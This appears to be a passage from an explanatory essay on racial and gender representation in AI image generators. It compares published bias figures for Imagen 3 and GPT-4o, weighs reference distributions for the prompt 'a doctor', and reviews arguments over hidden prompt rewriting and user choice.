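In August 2024, Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again, using a new image model, Imagen 3. Google offered the feature first to paying users writing in English (*New in Gemini*).

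### What later changes achieved

Academic researchers had meanwhile looked for ways to change the images without changing the prompt. Fair Diffusion, which Felix Friedrich and colleagues published in 2023, works while the model is removing noise. If the prompt contains a concept on a prepared list, such as "firefighter", the program picks a sex at random, using odds that the user can set. It then pushes each step towards that sex and away from the other. The model needs no retraining, but whoever writes the list has to foresee which prompts will produce biased images and which categories matter.

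The companies' own figures for later models show moderate gains. For *Imagen 3* (2024), Google generated 100 pictures for each of 140 professions. The share of people with the three lightest skin tones on the ten-point Monk scale was 59%, down from 71% for Imagen 2. The share with the four darkest tones rose from 5% to about 13%, nearly all of it in the lighter two of the four. With more general prompts for people, the share with the lightest tones fell less, from 69% to 64%. The change was larger for sex, as the share of those prompts that produced people of only one apparent sex fell from half with Imagen 2 to 15% with Imagen 3.

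OpenAI published racial figures in *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator that replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT. The company tested both with prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". These are the results for pictures of individuals:

| Group | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% |
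| Latino | 1% | 5% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% |

The white share fell by 23 percentage points and the Black share rose by 19. The combined share of the three Asian groups fell from 7% to 4%, although well over half of the world's people live in Asia. OpenAI said in 2022 that it aimed to reflect the world's population, but GPT-4o's mix is much closer to the population of the United States. Latino people are underrepresented compared with either population.

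OpenAI also ran each prompt 20 times and measured the share of prompts that produced more than one race. That share rose from 52% to 85%, but the test is lenient, because 19 white doctors and one Black doctor would count as a success. Even by this standard, more than half of the prompts for individuals produced 20 people of the same sex.

Greater diversity didn't reduce historical accuracy in this comparison. On prompts where the people should all look alike, such as "the founding fathers", the pictures matched expectations 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3. A system that interprets prompts better can apparently improve both diversity and accuracy. However, OpenAI's test covered only prompts with one expected answer. A model could score 100% and still draw every Roman soldier as Italian, even though the Roman army, like many historical settings, was mixed.

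Both companies compared a whole new model with an old one, so we can't tell from their figures how much any one measure helped. Google, for instance, trained Imagen 3 partly on captions written by its Gemini models. If those captions mention race as often for white people as for others, they could weaken a default that comes from human caption writers, even if Google didn't intend that.

The drawbacks of rewriting prompts are easier to measure. Popular AI describes an experiment in which 1,891 people tried to reproduce a target picture by writing prompts for DALL·E 2 or DALL·E 3. DALL·E 3 gave better results, but automatic rewriting removed 58% of its advantage. The experiment tested rewriting in general, not adding races to prompts specifically, but it shows that a system that fills in details can hinder people who have a particular picture in mind.

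### Whether such measures still operate

OpenAI's figure of 90% for DALL·E 3 suggests that its first approach had largely lapsed by 2025. Suppose that a system adds a race to a fraction *q* of neutral prompts, and that a share *r* of the races it adds are white. If *d* is the white share when it adds nothing, the overall share is

*W* = (1 − *q*)*d* + *qr*

Since *d* is at most 1, *q* is at most (1 − *W*) / (1 − *r*). Weights based on the world's population would make *r* about 0.11, so with *W* at 0.90, the system could have added a race to at most 11% of the prompts. With Leben's list, where *r* is a third, the limit is 15%.

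In Balestri's 2026 audit, software labelled 96% to 97% of faces white. By the same calculation, weights based on the world's population could have affected no more than 5% of those prompts. If the software missed many non-white faces and Gemini's true white share was 81%, the lowest figure its skin tones plausibly support, the limit for Gemini would be 21%. Either way, nothing like the 2022 technique was operating on most of these prompts.

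That doesn't prove the companies have abandoned the aim. Balestri didn't test the chat products, which may work under different instructions. OpenAI's test also included jobs and moods, while Balestri asked for little more than "a person", so a measure that works mainly on job prompts would hardly show up in his results. The gap between OpenAI's 67% and his 97% could come from any of these differences, from the change of model or from the labelling software. Running OpenAI's 2025 prompts on its current model, through both ChatGPT and the programming interface, would settle much of this.

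Official documents are less informative than they were in 2025. OpenAI published demographic results that year and promised further work, but its 2026 cards leave out such results. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions that a separate team tested "representation" but gives no results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026) promises "historically accurate scenes", which is what went wrong in 2024, but gives no figures on who appears in the images.

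Google also passes some of the responsibility to its customers. In *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, Google Cloud warns developers that the model may reproduce biases from its training data and may not understand their context, and tells them to check that images suit their intended audience. Developers can't check this well without figures on what the model draws by default, which Google could easily supply.

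Popular AI reported in November 2026 that one of OpenAI's APIs still revises image prompts automatically. But the revisions no longer have to mention race, and they can add national clichés without changing the racial default.

### Five answers to the prompt "a doctor"

OpenAI has at different times aimed for images that reflect the world's population, images that show groups in equal shares and, as a long-term goal in its 2025 card, images suited to each user's location. These targets can give very different results for the same prompt. Conitzer and Leben use the example of a doctor in the United States, where they estimate that Black people are about 14% of the population but 6% of doctors. The table adds the world's population to the options they consider.

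| Reference distribution | Black doctors in 100 pictures |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for the five racial groups in the US census | 20 |
| The world's population | About 16 |
| The population of the United States | 14 |
| Doctors in the United States | 6 |
| The training data | Unknown, possibly fewer than 6 |

The world figure assumes that sub-Saharan Africa has about 15% of the world's people and adds a little for Black people in North America. It is close to the American figure, so the choice of reference population makes little difference for Black doctors. It makes a large difference for white doctors, who would appear in about 60 pictures if the reference were the American population and in about 11 if it were the world's.

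**Equal shares** are less neutral than they look, because the result depends on how people are divided into groups. Each group gets 20% of the pictures if there are five groups, but about 14% if there are seven, as in the FairFace collection. Splitting "Asian" into three groups raises the number of Asian doctors. Conitzer and Leben add that equal shares can give a fifth of the pictures to a group that makes up 1% of the population. They also note that the American census has long counted people of Middle Eastern descent as white, and that many of them object to this.

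**Matching the world's population** suits a product with users everywhere, and it doesn't favor the country where the company is based. But most pictures have a setting, which affects who is likely to be in them. If pictures show doctors with English name badges and an American flag on the wall, a racial mix that matches the world's population wouldn't match that of any real hospital.

**Matching pictures to the user's country** solves that problem for people who want pictures of their own surroundings. Nearly all the doctors generated for users in Nigeria would be Black, while hardly any generated for users in Japan would be. It fails for a Japanese student preparing a talk about Nigeria, unless she names the country. It also makes the local majority the default, so the Canadian man of Asian descent who didn't see himself in Stable Diffusion's pictures of Canadians might still not see himself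 if the system knew where he lived.

**Matching the actual make-up of the occupation** is arguably the most accurate option, and the natural choice for an illustration in a report on American hospitals. But it requires specifying a country. Rich countries have far more doctors per person than poor ones, so a worldwide count of doctors would include a smaller share of Black people than the world's population does. These statistics exist for "a doctor" in many countries, but not for "a happy person" or "someone waiting for a bus". Images that match accurate figures can also preserve the effects of past exclusion, so some people would prefer a mix that shows who could be a doctor.

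Using **the training data** as the target seems to avoid decisions about justice, though it still requires a choice between matching everyone in the collection and matching only the people in pictures with captions like "a doctor". OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes one use of this target. OpenAI found that filtering out unwanted pictures had created new demographic biases or made existing ones worse, and it tried to make the filtered model no more biased than an unfiltered one. It didn't try to correct biases that were already in the data.

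Conitzer and Leben consider the demographics of the occupation and of the general population the best candidates to replace the default, because the first represents the world as it is and the second represents the world as it ideally should be. Their distinction usefully ties the choice to a purpose. A newspaper illustrating an article on the medical workforce has good reason to want the demographics of the occupation, while a publisher of children's books about careers may want those of the general population. Neither is more correct for someone who types "a doctor" and gives no purpose.

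### Arguments over whether and how to intervene

Some people would rather leave the model alone. They argue that a generator wrongs nobody by reproducing the pictures people have made and captioned. Its output is no more a claim about who can be a doctor than a library's collection of many old books about white doctors is. In their view, intervening replaces a record of society's habits with the preferences of a few employees. Conitzer and Leben make the related point that leaving the biases visible at least lets everyone see what the data are like.

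This is a reasonable objection to hidden changes, but a poor defence of the present defaults. If the newest models learned from pictures like those in LAION-400M, they exaggerate the white majority in that dataset, and anyone who wants them to reflect the data accurately should want engineers to correct them. The companies have also already filtered the data, rewritten captions and set the strength of guidance, so no option gives an unaltered reflection of the original data.

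Another objection is that users should get what they ask for, without a company quietly adding words to their request. Popular AI mentions someone making a storyboard in 2022 whose character changed ethnicity from one picture to the next. Random variation may have merits across millions of pictures, but for this user it was a defect. OpenAI now accepts that users should get what they explicitly ask for, and says its model should follow a stated race even if the result is historically inaccurate.

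The principle gives less guidance for a neutral prompt. The storyboard artist hadn't asked for a Black character, and probably hadn't asked for a white one either. The principle does support keeping a character the same once a user has accepted it, and letting users read any words the system has added. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist in 2022 that secrecy about such changes makes it hard for the public to judge how good a model is.

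Historical accuracy limits how far image models should diversify the people they depict, as Gemini showed, because inaccurate pictures of the past can mislead people about who held power and who suffered under it. Offert and Phan make this point from the opposite political direction to most of Gemini's critics. They argue that images of racially diverse Nazis erase the injustices that made a correction necessary, so Google had undercorrected, not "overcorrected" as is usually said. The term matters less than the remedy, which is to base the choice of people on the prompt's context. The need for accuracy in pictures of Vikings is no reason for "a person walking a dog" to produce a white person.

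When context doesn't settle whom to draw, any fixed default will leave someone out. OpenAI conceded in its DALL·E 3 system card that its chosen mix might not match "every, or even any" culture or region. Small groups do badly under all the population-based options. If a group makes up one person in a thousand, a proportional system would draw its members once in a thousand pictures, and most of them would never see themselves in response to a prompt that doesn't specify a group. A system that draws them well when they ask would serve them better.

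The most radical critics think that changing the output doesn't address the underlying problem. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called the 2022 technique a "sticking plaster" that makes the system seem less biased while society stays the same. Offert and Phan likewise think that such fixes conceal whiteness without removing it. The technique supports them in one respect, because DALL·E 2 needed the word "black" to draw a Black person reliably, an asymmetry that linguists call markedness. OpenAI secretly added the word, which hid the asymmetry from users but left it in the model.

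Changing the pictures could still affect what viewers see as the norm, even if the model's internal associations stay the same, because some experiments have found that seeing varied sets of generated faces reduces people's racial bias. The criticism also suggests a stricter test of any remedy. The test would check whether a neutral prompt produces a varied mix of people, and then whether adding "white" changes the clothes, background and mood of a picture as much as adding "Black" or "Asian" does. The second check is needed because a system could produce a varied mix and still change the rest of the picture more for some races than for others.

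### Asking the user or showing several pictures

A company can avoid part of the dispute by letting the user choose. If the prompt is "a doctor", the system could ask where the scene takes place. That one question would often be enough, since a clinic in Seoul suggests a good deal about the staff. But the prompt also leaves out the doctor's age, sex, build and clothes, and few people would answer questions about all of these before every picture. Saved preferences would reduce the number of questions, and OpenAI already refers users to its personalisation settings. However, a preference that suits a picture of a family party may not suit one for a history lesson.

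Showing several pictures takes less effort from the user. It should also be technically easy, since OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 can produce more than one picture from a single prompt in its thinking mode. But running the same prompt repeatedly would add little variety. If each picture has a 96% chance of showing a white person, four pictures generated independently will all show white people about 85% of the time (0.96⁴ ≈ 0.85). Even at 60%, this would happen about 13% of the time.

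The system would therefore have to vary the pictures on purpose, for example by setting them in hospitals in Leeds, Lagos, Seoul and São Paulo and labelling each picture with its city. The user could then see that the prompt hadn't specified a place and pick one, and no hidden rule would have decided what a doctor looks like. Somebody would still have to choose the cities and their order, which matters because people often take the first result they see. Rotating the settings would help. Naming a city may also bring in stereotyped clothes and landmarks, so the method would depend on how well the model draws ordinary life in each place.
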